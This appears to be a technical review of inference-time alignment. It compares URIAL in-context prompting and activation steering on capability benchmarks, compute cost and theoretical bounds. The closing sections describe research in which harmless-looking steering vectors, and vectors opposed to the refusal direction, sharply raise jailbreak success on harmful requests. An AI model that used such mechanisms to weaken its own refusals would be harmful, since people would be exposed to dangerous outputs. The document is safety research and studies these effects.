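| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.95 | 8.27 | 5.31 | 7.73 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

URIAL matched the instruct version on the first answer only for Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B-v0.1, the two models where it had previously outperformed the instruct version. Across all nine pairs, URIAL scored an average of 0.8 points lower on the first answer and 2.0 points lower on the second.

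Between Llama 2 and Llama 3, the 70B instruct model's first-answer score rose by 1.6 points, while the score of the base model with URIAL rose by only 0.1. Part of the widening gap reflects skills that developers now teach after pre-training. Llama-3-70B with URIAL trailed the instruct model by about 3.5 points in both mathematics and coding, subjects for which Lin and colleagues had recommended further training. But it also trailed by about two points in role-play and the humanities, where style and general knowledge should count for more.

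The two studies therefore agree more than their titles suggest. A short prompt could compete with the alignment training of 2023 on single questions, but it fell behind as alignment training improved. This gap is part of the alignment tax only if the developer wants a full assistant. A developer who wants a polite base model for single questions may lose little.

### How much decoding settings matter

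URIAL's results also depend on the settings used to pick tokens. Zhao and colleagues found that its published code uses a temperature of zero, which always selects the most likely token, and a penalty on repeating earlier tokens. With those settings, Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 on first answers without any examples and 7.00 with URIAL. Without examples, the base model did much worse at other settings, while the instruct version did well at nearly all of them. URIAL also made the base model more robust to changes in the settings, but not when it sampled freely at a temperature of 1.

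The settings don't explain all of the improvement. Lin and colleagues used a temperature of zero for every model, and Llama-2-7b still gained 1.43 points from URIAL. Zhao and colleagues found that a single good example raised Mistral's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 2.9% to 12.0%. That benchmark uses a judge to compare each answer with one from GPT-4-Turbo, and it corrects for length.

The content of the examples also mattered. Removing the general instruction made little difference. Keeping the three answers but removing their questions barely lowered Mistral's score, from 6.99 to 6.94, while pairing each question with an answer from an unrelated subject lowered it to 4.13. The examples seem to work mostly by showing the model what an answer looks like.

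### Adding more examples

Newer models can read far longer prompts, so Zhao and colleagues tried up to 50 examples with Mistral-7B-v0.2 and 250 with Llama-3.1-8B. They drew the examples from SkillMix, a set of 4,000 high-quality questions and answers written by GPT-4-Turbo. Scores for first answers stopped improving after 10–30 examples. Scores for follow-up answers fell as the number of examples grew, eventually dropping below those of the base model without any examples.

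Choosing the examples carefully helped more. The team tried 100 candidates for a fourth example and kept the one with the best MT-Bench score, then repeated the search for a fifth and sixth. This raised Llama-3.1-8B's first-answer score from 6.95 to 7.81, still below the instruct version's 8.27. The gain is probably inflated because the search used the benchmark's own questions. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the win rate rose only from 7.3% to 8.2%, while ten random SkillMix examples reached 15.1%. The search also adds work during development, since testing 100 candidates on 80 questions requires generating and judging 8,000 first answers for the fourth example alone.

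The weakness on follow-up questions comes partly from the examples, which all end after one answer. When Zhao and colleagues extended URIAL's three examples to two-turn conversations, Llama-3.1-8B's second-answer score rose from 5.31 to 6.44. Adding three two-turn examples from SkillMix to the original three raised it to 6.71, still a full point below the instruct version.

With up to 50 examples, fine-tuning the base Mistral model gave almost the same first-answer scores as putting the same examples in the prompt. On Llama, prompting did better with 3–30 examples, and fine-tuning needed at least 2,000 to match prompting's best result. Fine-tuning did better on follow-up questions for both models, even though both methods used single-turn examples.

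Prompting stays closer to the original model than fine-tuning does. Zhao and colleagues measured the KL divergence between next-token distributions on 25 fixed answers. URIAL changed Mistral's predictions noticeably only for the first few tokens, while fine-tuning on three examples changed them throughout the answer. This fits the case for leaving the weights frozen, but a small divergence does not show that the model keeps its abilities. Neither Lin's nor Zhao's team compared a base model with and without URIAL on standard tests of knowledge. Askell and colleagues made a similar comparison for their longer prompt. Besides its effects on coding, they found that it made models of all sizes slightly worse at predicting the last word of a passage, though changes in the test's formatting affected that score far more.

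### Newer models, hostile prompts and long conversations

Few studies have tested this approach on base models from 2025 or later. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, included URIAL-style prompts in a study of SmolLM3 3B, Olmo 3 7B and Olmo 3 32B. They measured how much extra information a base model needs to reach a given score by counting the bits in a compressed prompt, a set of training examples or a change to the weights.

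A program of only 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised Olmo 3 32B's accuracy on school mathematics to 72.2%, when none of the three models had exceeded 29.6% without help. The shortest programs were mostly prompts, so a few well-chosen lines can raise scores substantially. Higher scores usually required training data or new weights, and even those did not always close the gap with the post-trained model. The SmolLM3 base model reached at best 58.4% in mathematics and 49.6% in following explicit instructions, against 82.8% and 70.5% for the post-trained model. The comparison somewhat favors the post-trained model, because its post-training data included practice material for both tests.

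The evidence on safety is weaker. The version of URIAL printed in Zhao and colleagues' paper replaces the torture and interrogation examples with an arithmetic problem and instructions for frying a turkey, and its instruction contains nothing about safety. Zhao and colleagues did not test safety. The published safety scores and the MT-Bench scores may therefore come from different prompts.

In *Take Off the Training Wheels! Progressive In-Context Learning for Effective Alignment*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) used Lin and colleagues' test with their own examples and GPT-4 as the judge throughout. Llama-2-7b with examples scored 1.98 out of 5 for safety, compared with 4.29 in the original study. The examples don't fully explain the difference, because the official Mistral chat model's score also fell, from 4.75 to 2.00, so safety scores from the two studies are not comparable. Within Liu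 and colleagues' results, the chat versions of Llama-2-7b and Llama-2-13b both scored 5.00, while the base models with examples scored 1.98 and 4.09.

Neither team ran systematic jailbreak attacks. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) tests examples under such attacks, but the models it lists are chat or instruct models. Without an added defence, jailbreaks cut the share of safe answers from 99.8% to 86.5% for Llama-2-7B-Chat and from 94.8% to 35.4% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A base model with URIAL has no safety training, so it may well do worse, but none of these studies measured it.

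Lin and colleagues' paper also offers little evidence about long conversations. MT-Bench conversations end after two answers, and the paper's only longer example is a four-turn conversation about a cocktail.

### What the prompt costs to run

URIAL's standard prompt has 671 words, or 1,011 tokens. At the same ratio of tokens to words, Mistral's average answer of 186 words is about 280 tokens. With an illustrative 50-token request, the request and answer total about 330 tokens without the prompt and 1,341 with it. The next table compares the three prompt lengths that Lin and colleagues tested, using the same request and answer.

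| Examples in the prompt | Prompt tokens | Prompt's share of all tokens | Arithmetic compared with no prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 543 | 62% | 2.6× |
| 3 | 1,011 | 75% | 4.1× |
| 8 | 2,026 | 86% | 7.1× |

The last column assumes that the model processes the full prompt again for every request. A longer prompt increases delay less than it increases computation, because the model can process many prompt tokens at once but must generate output tokens one at a time.

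Caching removes most of this cost. Since the prompt never changes, a server can process it once, store the intermediate results and reuse them for every user. Each new token still has to draw on the stored results. For Llama-2-7b, which has 32 layers that are each 4,096 numbers wide, this takes roughly

4 × 4,096 × 32 × 1,011 ≈ 0.53 billion operations

per token. The rest of the model needs about 14 billion, so the extra arithmetic is around 4%, compared with 100% for best-of-2. The stored results fill about 530 megabytes at the usual precision, and requests can share one copy. A system that retrieves different examples for each request can't save computation in this way, because the text keeps changing.

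A prompt with many examples requires a lot of computation even with caching. About 50 SkillMix examples fill Mistral-7B-v0.2's context of 32,000 tokens, so 30 take up around 19,000. Attending to those 30 examples adds an estimated 70% to the arithmetic for each generated token.

Liu and colleagues measured a much larger slowdown with Llama-2-7b, which took 5.8 times as long with examples as without. Every answer in their test was exactly 4,096 tokens long, and they used no extra techniques to speed up generation, so this figure is a poor guide to the slowdown in a well-optimised service. They reduced the slowdown by removing the examples after the first ten tokens of the answer, when the model's approach to responding is usually set, and copying some of the examples' activations into the later computation. This took only 7% longer than using no examples and slightly improved overall quality.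 But the method requires access to the activations, and it often failed on lists, where the model needs fresh guidance for each new item.

The length of URIAL's prompt matters less now that models have longer context windows. Its 1,011 tokens take up a quarter of Llama 2's 4,096-token window, but less than 1% of Llama 3.1's 128,000-token window. Thirty long examples would still take up about 15% of Llama 3.1's window.

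### Why access to a base model matters

URIAL can work through a text-only interface, but only with a base model. Zhao and colleagues could test GPT-4's base version only because OpenAI gave them access through a researcher programme. Ordinary customers had access to the alignment-trained version, which doesn't need URIAL and might perform worse with it. Adding the prompt to Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 lowered its average MT-Bench score from 7.55 to 7.21.

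The method is therefore mainly useful to companies that train their own models and to people who download open base models. Lin and colleagues suggest using it to check a model's progress during pre-training, before an aligned version exists. The operator of a public service has to add the prompt on its own server and keep users from sending text to the model without it.

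## Steering a model's internal activations: the cost in ability and reliability

Activation steering changes a model's activations directly, whereas a prompt changes them indirectly by giving the model more text to process. Steering requires access to the model's internals but takes up no room in the context window. It works on both base and instruct models.

### How researchers make a steering vector

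At each layer, a language model represents every token as a list of numbers, 4,096 of them in Llama-2-7b. To find a direction that corresponds to some behaviour, researchers run the model on two sets of texts that differ mainly in that behaviour. They average the activations for each set and subtract:

v = average activation with the behaviour − average activation without it

While the model is answering a request, a program adds this vector to the activation h at one or more layers:

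h′ = h + α · v

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the model away from the behaviour. *AlphaSteer* (2025) describes the usual method for refusal, which compares the activations at the last token of prompts the model refuses with those of prompts it answers. Suppose an activation had only two numbers, and the averages were (3, 1) for refused prompts and (1, 2) for answered ones. Subtracting the second average from the first gives the vector (2, −1). At α = 0.5, a request with the activation (1.5, 2) would move to (2.5, 1.5), closer to the refused prompts.

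There are other ways to find a direction. Principal component analysis (PCA) takes the direction that accounts for most of the differences between paired examples. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to tell the two sets apart, and its weights give a direction. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks activations down into many features, ideally one per concept, and each feature has a direction that can be added to the model's activations.

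The examples used to steer a model have to differ in the behavior being steered. In *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024) wanted to make a base model refuse harmful requests. Contrasting harmful requests with harmless ones did not work because the model complied with both, so they contrasted good and bad responses to harmful requests instead.

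### What the addition costs to compute

Steering all 32 layers of Llama-2-7b takes about 131,000 additions per token, around a thousandth of 1% of the roughly 14 billion operations the model itself needs. The vectors take up about a quarter of a megabyte, compared with some 530 megabytes for the stored results of URIAL's prompt. If the vector and strength never change, the operator can build them into the layer as a constant, which eliminates the run-time overhead.

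Developing steering vectors can also take little data and compute. Wolf and colleagues used 128 pairs of examples per vector, and all their experiments took no more than four hours on two GPUs. Any substantial tax must therefore be a loss in the model's abilities, reliability or range of use.

### Why a small dose looks nearly free

Wolf and colleagues compare two quantities as steering strength increases. The first, which ranges from −1 to 1, is the probability of an aligned response minus that of a misaligned one. The second, which they call helpfulness, is the probability of the correct answer to an unrelated question.

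Steering raises or lowers the score used to compute each possible next token's probability. The vector consistently favours aligned answers when a request concerns the target behaviour. On a medical genetics question, though, there is no particular reason for the vector to favour right or wrong answers. It raises the scores of some wrong answers and lowers others, and these opposing changes nearly cancel when they are small.

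Here is an invented example. The model starts with a 25% chance of an aligned response, and each unit of strength multiplies the odds of one by e, or about 2.7. On an unrelated question, the correct answer has a probability of 60% and two wrong answers have 20% each. Each unit of strength raises the score of one wrong answer by 0.5 and lowers the other's by 0.5, so the probability of the correct answer is

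0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2 · e^(α/2) + 0.2 · e^(−α/2))

| Strength α | Aligned response | Correct answer to the unrelated question |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 60.0% |
| 0.5 | 35% | 59.3% |
| 1 | 48% | 57.1% |
| 2 | 71% | 49.3% |
| 4 | 95% | 28.5% |

The first unit of steering strength adds about 23 points of alignment and lowers accuracy by 3 points. Raising the strength from 2 to 4 adds about 24 points of alignment but lowers accuracy by 21. For small x, the linear terms in eˣ + e⁻ˣ cancel, leaving approximately 2 + x². Doubling a small strength therefore roughly doubles the gain in alignment but quadruples the loss in accuracy.

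### The two theorems

Wolf and colleagues' first theorem gives a lower bound on alignment. Let B(α) be the alignment score at strength α. Then

B(α) ≥ tanh(½ · Δ · λ · α + arctanh B(0))

Here λ is how far the model's final layer moves per unit of strength, and Δ is the margin by which that movement separates aligned answers from misaligned ones. The logarithm of the odds of an aligned response rises by at least Δ · λ for each unit of strength. The curve is nearly straight in the middle and flattens as B approaches 1. The theorem as printed omits the ½ that appears in its proof, but this affects only how fast the curve rises, not its shape.

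The second theorem gives an upper bound on helpfulness. If P(α) is the probability of the correct answer, then

P(α) ≤ P(0) / (P(0) + (1 − P(0)) · k · (1 + ½ · s² · α²))

Here s is how much one unit of steering strength spreads out the scores of unrelated answers, and k is a constant, at most ½, that reflects how loose the bound is. The result holds with probability 1 − 2/T, where T is the number of likely answers considered. When α is near zero, the bound falls with the square of α.

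The proofs depend on three assumptions:

- The final layer moves in proportion to α, at least for small strengths.
- The movement separates aligned from misaligned answers in a straight-line (linear) way, with a margin of at least Δ.
- On unrelated questions, the movement affects the scores of the likely answers at random, so the correct answer is as likely to gain on a wrong one as to lose to it.

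In Wolf and colleagues' tests, the first assumption held approximately when α was not too large. The third also looked reasonable, because the changes in the scores of the ten most likely answers roughly followed a bell curve whose width grew in proportion to α. The second is the most demanding. They also prove a version in which the vector misclassifies a few unlikely answers, but that guarantee holds only up to a certain steering strength, because stronger steering could also promote the misclassified answers.

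Under the strict assumptions, a large enough α produces an aligned response to any adversarial prompt. Wolf and colleagues count this as an advantage over prompting, because earlier theoretical work found that a long enough adversarial prompt can undo a prompt-based defence. But as α grows, average accuracy on multiple-choice questions falls to the level of guessing, which is 25% with four options.

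Steering also reduces accuracy more when coverage is low, meaning that the unsteered model rarely gives an aligned response. Raising the chance of an aligned response from 25% to 50% requires increasing the log-odds by 1.1, while reaching 50% from 1% requires an increase of 4.6. The larger increase takes about four times the steering strength and, as long as the quadratic rule holds, causes about 17 times the loss in accuracy.

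The second theorem is weaker evidence than it may seem that small doses reduce helpfulness only slightly. It gives an upper bound on helpfulness, and the true value can be low even when the bound is high. The theorem also doesn't prove that small doses do any harm, because with k at ½ the bound drops below the original accuracy only when α exceeds about 1.4/s. For the values of s that Wolf and colleagues fitted to their results, 0.33 to 0.66, that threshold is roughly 2 to 4. The case for small doses therefore depends on the cancellation argument and on experiments.

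### What Wolf and colleagues measured

The main experiments used the base and chat versions of Llama 2 13B, a model from 2023. Wolf and colleagues steered the base version towards refusing harmful instructions and disagreeing with racist statements, and the chat version towards the opposite behaviours. They scored each behaviour on 100 prompts, then asked the steered models 100 multiple-choice questions in each of several subjects, including international law, medical genetics and computer science.

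Behaviour followed the predicted S-shaped curve, while accuracy peaked near zero steering strength and fell on both sides like a parabola. A strength of 2.5 was enough to turn every behaviour score from negative to positive, with a loss of accuracy that Wolf and colleagues call "still not too great". The chat model's coding scores also peaked near zero, and results from Llama 3.1 8B further supported these findings.

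The shape of the curves is better established than their size. Wolf and colleagues estimated Δλ, the rate of improvement in alignment, at 0.5 to 3 by fitting the curve to the behaviour scores, but at only 0.1 to 0.4 by measuring the separation between answers directly. They say the estimates differ because most of the change in behaviour happens within a narrow range of steering strengths. Still, the formula needs a freely chosen constant to fit the data, so developers can't use it to predict how much steering a new model will tolerate.

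They also concede that fine-tuning could preserve helpfulness better than steering. Steering takes one large step in a single direction, with random effects on everything else, while training takes many small steps on several behaviours at once and doesn't necessarily add the same noise. This is the reverse of the usual case for inference-time methods, which is that leaving the weights frozen preserves helpfulness better than changing them.

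### Steering compared with a prompt

*AxBench* (2025), the first large comparison of steering methods, covered 500 target concepts and found that simple baselines did better than sparse autoencoders. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, partly dispute this. They used labelled examples to choose and name the autoencoder's features, and came close to AxBench's results for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. AxBench has a more basic limitation as a measure of the alignment tax, because its only checks for side effects are whether the answer is fluent and whether it addresses the request.

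In October 2026, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, introduced SteerScope, a much broader test. It compares 19 steering methods with two kinds of prompting, LoRA and full fine-tuning, which makes 23 in all. The models are instruct versions of Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion weights. For each concept, DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote 72 pairs of answers, one with the concept and one without. SteerScope has 15 metrics:

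- one for how clearly an answer expresses the target concept, on a scale from 0 to 2
- eleven for side effects, covering fluency, relevance to the request, knowledge, mathematics, language understanding, following explicit instructions, truthfulness, two kinds of social bias, jailbreaks and over-refusal
- one for whether the effect carries over to other languages
- two for how much the method depends on its training examples.

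Yang and colleagues tried up to 14 strengths for each adjustable method. Their main prompting baseline was a short prompt that DeepSeek-V3.2 had written for the target concept. On both models, no steering method expressed the concept more strongly than that prompt without causing larger side effects on average.

The strongest competing method was A-PSR, which learns a direction for every layer and varies the strength from token to token. At its selected strength, it raised the concept score by 1.20 points on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger one. The eleven side-effect measures worsened by an average of 11% of their ranges on the smaller model and 12% on the larger one.

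The next table comes from a separate test of the 9-billion-weight model on 50 concepts (15 for full fine-tuning). Scores run from 0 to 2, and changes are relative to the model without steering. The last column averages results for Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish.

| Method | Gain in concept score | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency | Loss of relevance, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
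| Written prompt | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Fixed one-line prompt | 1.45 | 0.51 | −0.03 | 0.70 |
| A-PSR | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| LoRA | 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.51 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.21 | 0.52 |
| Difference of averages | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.67 |

A-PSR, the best steering method, expressed the concept more strongly than LoRA fine-tuning, with almost the same loss of relevance and fluency. On the smaller model, it again had the larger gain (1.31 against 1.08) but lost more relevance (0.48 against 0.30). Both methods had larger side effects than a well-written prompt. The plain difference of averages, the textbook steering method, did badly on every measure.

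Fine-tuning was at a disadvantage because each concept had only 24 labelled examples. LoRA's gain on the larger model shrank to 0.09 on a combined score of expression, relevance and fluency, while A-PSR still gained 0.91 and the written prompt, which needs no examples, gained 1.06. These results are weak evidence about alignment training, which uses far more data.

The average over side effects could also depend on how much each one counts, so Yang and colleagues drew a million random sets of weights. When they drew the weights evenly from all possible combinations, in more than 99.8% of draws no other method beat the written prompt on both expression and side effects. When a few measures dominated the average, that share fell to 89% for the smaller model and 92% for the larger.

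Prompting isn't the best choice for every purpose. A-PSR had a higher combined score than the written prompt (a gain of 1.18 against 1.03 on the larger model), and the written prompt has no setting for the strength of its effect. A developer who needs a very strong effect might accept A-PSR's side effects.

The choice of target concepts is a bigger limitation for judging alignment. Most were everyday topics and features of text, code or mathematics, drawn from a list of concepts that a sparse autoencoder had identified, and nobody was trying to persuade the model not to mention them. The examples also worked each concept into the answer even where it didn't fit, so some loss of relevance was intended. These results don't show whether a vector for honesty or harmlessness would disturb ordinary answers more or less.

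One of SteerScope's findings bears on Wolf and colleagues' theory. Weak steering sometimes improved scores on unrelated tests, and in a check on general knowledge, reversing the vector removed the improvement or turned it into a loss. If the effect on unrelated questions were random, reversing the vector shouldn't matter on average. A concept vector can evidently carry other content, and when that content works against a task, the loss may at first grow in proportion to α, without the range near zero where steering does little harm.

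### One strength for every prompt

A developer normally chooses a strength once and then keeps it for all users. Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSteer-BENCH*, tested steering under this constraint in March 2026. They used multiple-choice questions about eight behaviours, such as refusal, flattery and hallucination. They selected the strength that gave the best control on separate questions, then applied three tests:

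1. Control. The target answer must have an average probability of at least 0.70, at least 0.15 more than without steering. Accuracy must also rise by at least 0.05, and the effect must not vary too much between questions.
2. Ability. Accuracy on four general tests must not fall by more than two percentage points on average.
3. Robustness. When the prompt changes, the target answer must keep at least 80% of its earlier probability, even in the worst case.

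The ability losses depended greatly on the method. Here are the changes for Llama-2-7B-Chat, in percentage points, averaged over vectors for the eight behaviours.

| Method | Reading (RACE) | Knowledge (MMLU) | Elementary science (OpenBookQA) | Language tasks (GLUE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages | −0.3 | +0.1 | +1.0 | −0.4 |
| PCA | −20.4 | −14.4 | −16.3 | +3.6 |
| Linear probe | −9.6 | −5.3 | −5.4 | +0.4 |

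PCA's losses on this model mostly brought no benefit, since it also lowered accuracy on the refusal questions, from 66% to 62%. On Llama-2-13B-Chat, all of PCA's losses were below five points. Part of the damage comes from how Ding and colleagues chose the steering strength, because they selected for control and ignored ability. A developer who also checked general ability would presumably have rejected some of the settings. On most models, they used α = 1 for the difference of averages and α = 20 for the other methods, but these numbers aren't comparable between methods because the vectors have different lengths.

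Only the refusal vectors went through every robustness test, with two methods (difference of averages and a linear probe) on four models. None of the eight combinations of method and model passed the control test. The difference of averages passed the ability test on all four models, while the linear probe failed it on all four, with losses of 5 to 11 points.

The next table shows the average probability of the target answer when the model is steered with the difference-of-averages vector. A random choice between the two options would give 0.50.

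| Condition | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Llama-2-13B-Chat | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| Steering, original prompt | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Prompt describes an official evaluation | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Options labelled 1 and 2, not A and B | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| Prompt imposes a fixed standpoint | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
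| Question in Chinese | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Question encoded in Base64 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.48 |

The first two changes to the prompt did little harm to the Llama models and sometimes strengthened the effect. For Qwen, relabelling the options lowered the average probability only from 0.66 to 0.61, but accuracy fell from 82% to 56% because many answers were close to even odds. Building the vector from a tenth of the examples made almost no difference for any of the four models.

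Base64 rewrites text as letters, digits and symbols that a computer can decode. Encoding the questions this way brought every steered model down to about chance, which Ding and colleagues treat as evidence that steering is brittle. But small models may be unable to read the encoded questions, in which case they would guess with or without steering. Ding and colleagues' tables of results under changed prompts cover only steered models, so they don't show which explanation is right. The results for Chinese and the new labels have the same problem.

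The third test also favors combinations that start with a lower target probability. Only Gemma-7B with the difference-of-averages vector passed. Its target probability fell from 0.58 to 0.48, which is 83% of the original value. Llama-2-7B-Chat ended slightly higher, at 0.51, but failed because it had started at 0.77. A fairer test would measure how much of the gain from steering remains, using the unsteered model's result on the same changed prompt as the baseline.

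The Base64 results illustrate that steering can move the activations without controlling the answer. In Llama-2-13B-Chat, the linear probe's vector shifted the final activations further on encoded questions than on normal ones, and more consistently in one direction, but the rate of target answers still fell to chance. Wolf and colleagues' guarantee requires the shift to separate good answers from bad ones on the given prompt, which even a large, consistent shift can fail to do.

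### Gated and conditional steering

Defenders of steering can reply that adding the same vector to every token is a crude way to use it. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026), the source of A-PSR, starts from the observation that a prompt also changes activations, but by different amounts at different tokens. Its method learns to imitate those changes. It uses one direction per layer and a gate, which computes the strength from the current activation:

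h′ = h + α · g(h) · v

In the paper's experiments, the method did better than earlier steering methods and compared well with prompting on AxBench and on persona tasks. Prompting was still better for complex explicit instructions, which a single direction per layer can't represent.

SteerScope supports part of this reply. Methods that learned from examples generally had better trade-offs than those that only computed averages or components, and A-PSR did far better than the plain difference of averages. But training helps only if its objective is suitable. A linear probe is trained to classify activations rather than to produce good answers, and it did poorly in both benchmarks. A-PSR learns from the effects of a prompt, so somebody must write the prompt and train the gate for each target. This saves the computation and context space that the prompt would use, but the savings are small if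 the prompt is short and cached.

Conditional steering leaves most requests alone. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024) notes that an ordinary refusal vector makes a model refuse everything. Its method, CAST, uses a second vector to represent a condition, such as a harmful request, and steers only if the activation's similarity to this vector is on the chosen side of a threshold. *AlphaSteer* pursues the same goal with a learned matrix in place of a fixed vector. The matrix maps the activations of harmless requests to approximately zero, so steering adds almost nothing to them.

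Conditional steering could remove most of the performance tax. If steering lowers accuracy by 10 points whenever it is active, and the condition wrongly applies to 2% of harmless requests, the average loss on harmless requests is 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 points. However, the method is only as reliable as its detector. CAST's results are highly sensitive to the threshold and other settings, and the method does not steer the model on harmful requests that the detector misses. It also offers little for qualities such as honesty that a developer wants in every answer.

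The other common reply is that developers can tune the steering strength. This is easier than with fine-tuning, which needs another training run to change the strength, and Wolf and colleagues' results suggest that light steering is often worth its side effects. But SteerScope already allowed a choice of strengths for the adjustable methods, and side effects generally grew along with the intended effect. Tuning lets developers choose how much of each to accept, but it doesn't improve the trade-off. It also takes work for each model and behaviour, and a setting that suits English may not suit other languages. On the smaller Gemma model, relevance fell further in the other languages than in English for 11 of the 13 methods with a worthwhile effect.

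FaithSteer-BENCH tested only fixed vectors, so it is weak evidence against the newer designs. SteerScope included gated steering, but neither benchmark tested a method like CAST that switches itself off, which in theory has the best chance of leaving ordinary answers intact.

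## Steering for harmless purposes: the cost in safety

A steering vector can make a model easier to misuse without lowering its accuracy, even when nobody intends this. A company might steer a model to refuse fewer innocent requests, or to write answers that other software can read, and find that it now fulfils more harmful requests too. *Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026) tested both uses on three instruct models. In its set-up, the developer applies one fixed vector to every request, and attackers can only send requests and read the answers.

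### Steering towards compliance and JSON

For the compliance vector, Xiong and colleagues paired each of 100 harmless instructions with the start of a refusal and the start of a helpful answer. They used PCA to find the direction that separates the two, and added it at nine layers. For the second vector, they compared activations for 400 harmless requests with and without an instruction to answer in JSON.

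Both vectors did what the developer would want on 100 new requests of each kind.

| Measure | Gemma-7B | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests refused, no steering | 18% | 9% | 2% |
| Harmless requests refused, compliance steering | 1% | 6% | 0% |
| Valid JSON, no steering | 69% | 61% | 63% |
| Valid JSON, JSON steering | 81% | 74% | 69% |

GPT-4 also rated the compliance-steered answers to harmless requests slightly higher for all three models, so an ordinary quality check would have shown an improvement. The next table gives the attack success rate on HarmBench, a standard set of 400 harmful requests, first with the requests as written and then with an automated jailbreak attack.

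| Model | Requests | No steering | Compliance steering | JSON steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | as written | 0% | 16.0% | 11.5% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | with attack | 77.0% | 94.3% | 88.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | as written | 2.0% | 38.5% | 20.0% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | with attack | 71.0% | 81.3% | 79.5% |
| Gemma-7B | as written | 3.3% | 25.5% | 15.5% |
| Gemma-7B | with attack | 71.0% | 93.5% | 90.3% |

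Llama-3 had the worst tradeoff. Compliance steering removed two mistaken refusals in 100 harmless requests but added 146 harmful answers in 400 harmful requests. Unlike Llama-3, Gemma had a real over-refusal problem to fix.

The way Xiong and colleagues set the strength of the compliance vector probably exaggerates how much the vector reduces safety. They tuned the strength on Llama-3 for good answers to harmless requests and a low refusal rate on harmful questions. A developer with harmless aims would have measured refusals on harmless questions instead, and might have chosen a weaker setting.

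The results with the attack are also less certain than they look. With compliance steering, the attack on Llama-3 succeeded 81% of the time in the main test but 93% in a second set of results. That gap is larger than the 10-point rise that steering caused in the main test. Xiong and colleagues report success rates near 99%, but the highest in their tables is 94.25%. The unsteered models already fulfilled more than 70% of harmful requests under attack, so refusal alone gave limited protection even before steering.

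The JSON result is more surprising, since a text format has nothing to do with refusal. The size of the effect depends on the test. On a different set of harmful questions, JSON steering lowered refusals by 2 to 15 percentage points according to one automatic judge and by 3 to 5 according to another. Without steering, Llama-3 refused 25% of those questions by the first judge's count and 86% by the second's. Xiong and colleagues also used the first judge to count refusals of harmless requests, so the 2% refusal rate they report for Llama-3 on those requests may be too low.

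They also didn't test whether a written instruction to answer in JSON weakens refusal by the same amount, so it isn't clear how much of the harm comes from steering and how much from the format.

### How a harmless vector could weaken refusal

Xiong and colleagues' main explanation concerns the first few tokens of an answer. They split the probability of a response y to a request x into two parts:

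p(y | x) = p(first k tokens | x) · p(remaining tokens | x, first k tokens)

Earlier research suggests that safety training acts mostly on the first part of a response. A model that begins with "Sorry" will almost always go on to refuse. Steering towards compliance makes the model more likely to begin with "Sure", and steering towards JSON makes it more likely to begin with an opening bracket. After such a start, the model tends to continue in the same manner, and safety training has done little to make it refuse later in the response.

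To check this, the team had another model write 125 harmful answers and measured the KL divergence between the steered and unsteered models' predictions at each token. The divergence was highest over the first few tokens and fell quickly. URIAL's prompt also changed a base model's predictions mainly at the start. The KL measurement shows where steering changes the predictions most, but not whether the early change causes the harmful answers. Switching off the steering for only the opening tokens would test that more directly.

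The early-token account helps explain why the trade was so lopsided for Llama-3. The model's attack success rate rose from 2% to 38.5%, which means the odds of a harmful answer rose by a factor of about 31. If steering also divided the odds of refusing a harmless request by 31, the refusal rate would fall from 2% to less than 0.1%, which fits the measured 0%. A single push towards answering could therefore account for both results. The trade would still be lopsided, because before steering the model made hundreds of correct refusals and almost no mistaken ones.

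A second explanation is that steering can shift the model's representation of a harmful request toward that of a harmless one. Before steering, a simple classifier can separate harmful requests from harmless ones using their activations at any layer. Suppose the model refuses when a score w · h is above zero, where h is the activation and w is a fixed direction. Adding the scaled steering vector α · v to the activation changes the score by α · (w · v). If a harmful request scores 2 and steering changes the score by −3, the new score is −1 and the model doesn't refuse.

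On a two-dimensional map of activations from a late layer, 60.8% of harmful requests crossed to the harmless side under compliance steering and 58.2% under JSON steering. Although these shares are nearly equal, compliance steering produced about twice as many harmful answers as JSON steering on Llama-3. Crossing to the harmless side of the map is evidently a poor guide to what the model will do. Xiong and colleagues treat the map as an illustration because the technique behind it distorts distances.

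### Overlap with the refusal direction

Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, tested the idea of internal interference more thoroughly. They built vectors for nine behaviours, including flattery, openness and self-awareness, and steered six instruct models towards and away from each. They then sent the models 100 harmful requests, both as written and with two simple attacks. Depending on the vector, the attack success rate rose by up to 57 percentage points or fell by up to 50.

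A model's refusal direction is its average activation for harmful requests minus its average for harmless ones. Steering vectors that pointed away from this direction raised the attack success rate, while those that pointed along it lowered the rate. For one of the attacks, the degree of overlap with the refusal direction accounted for at least 85% of the variation in success rate between vectors in the five larger models, but only 2% in the smallest.

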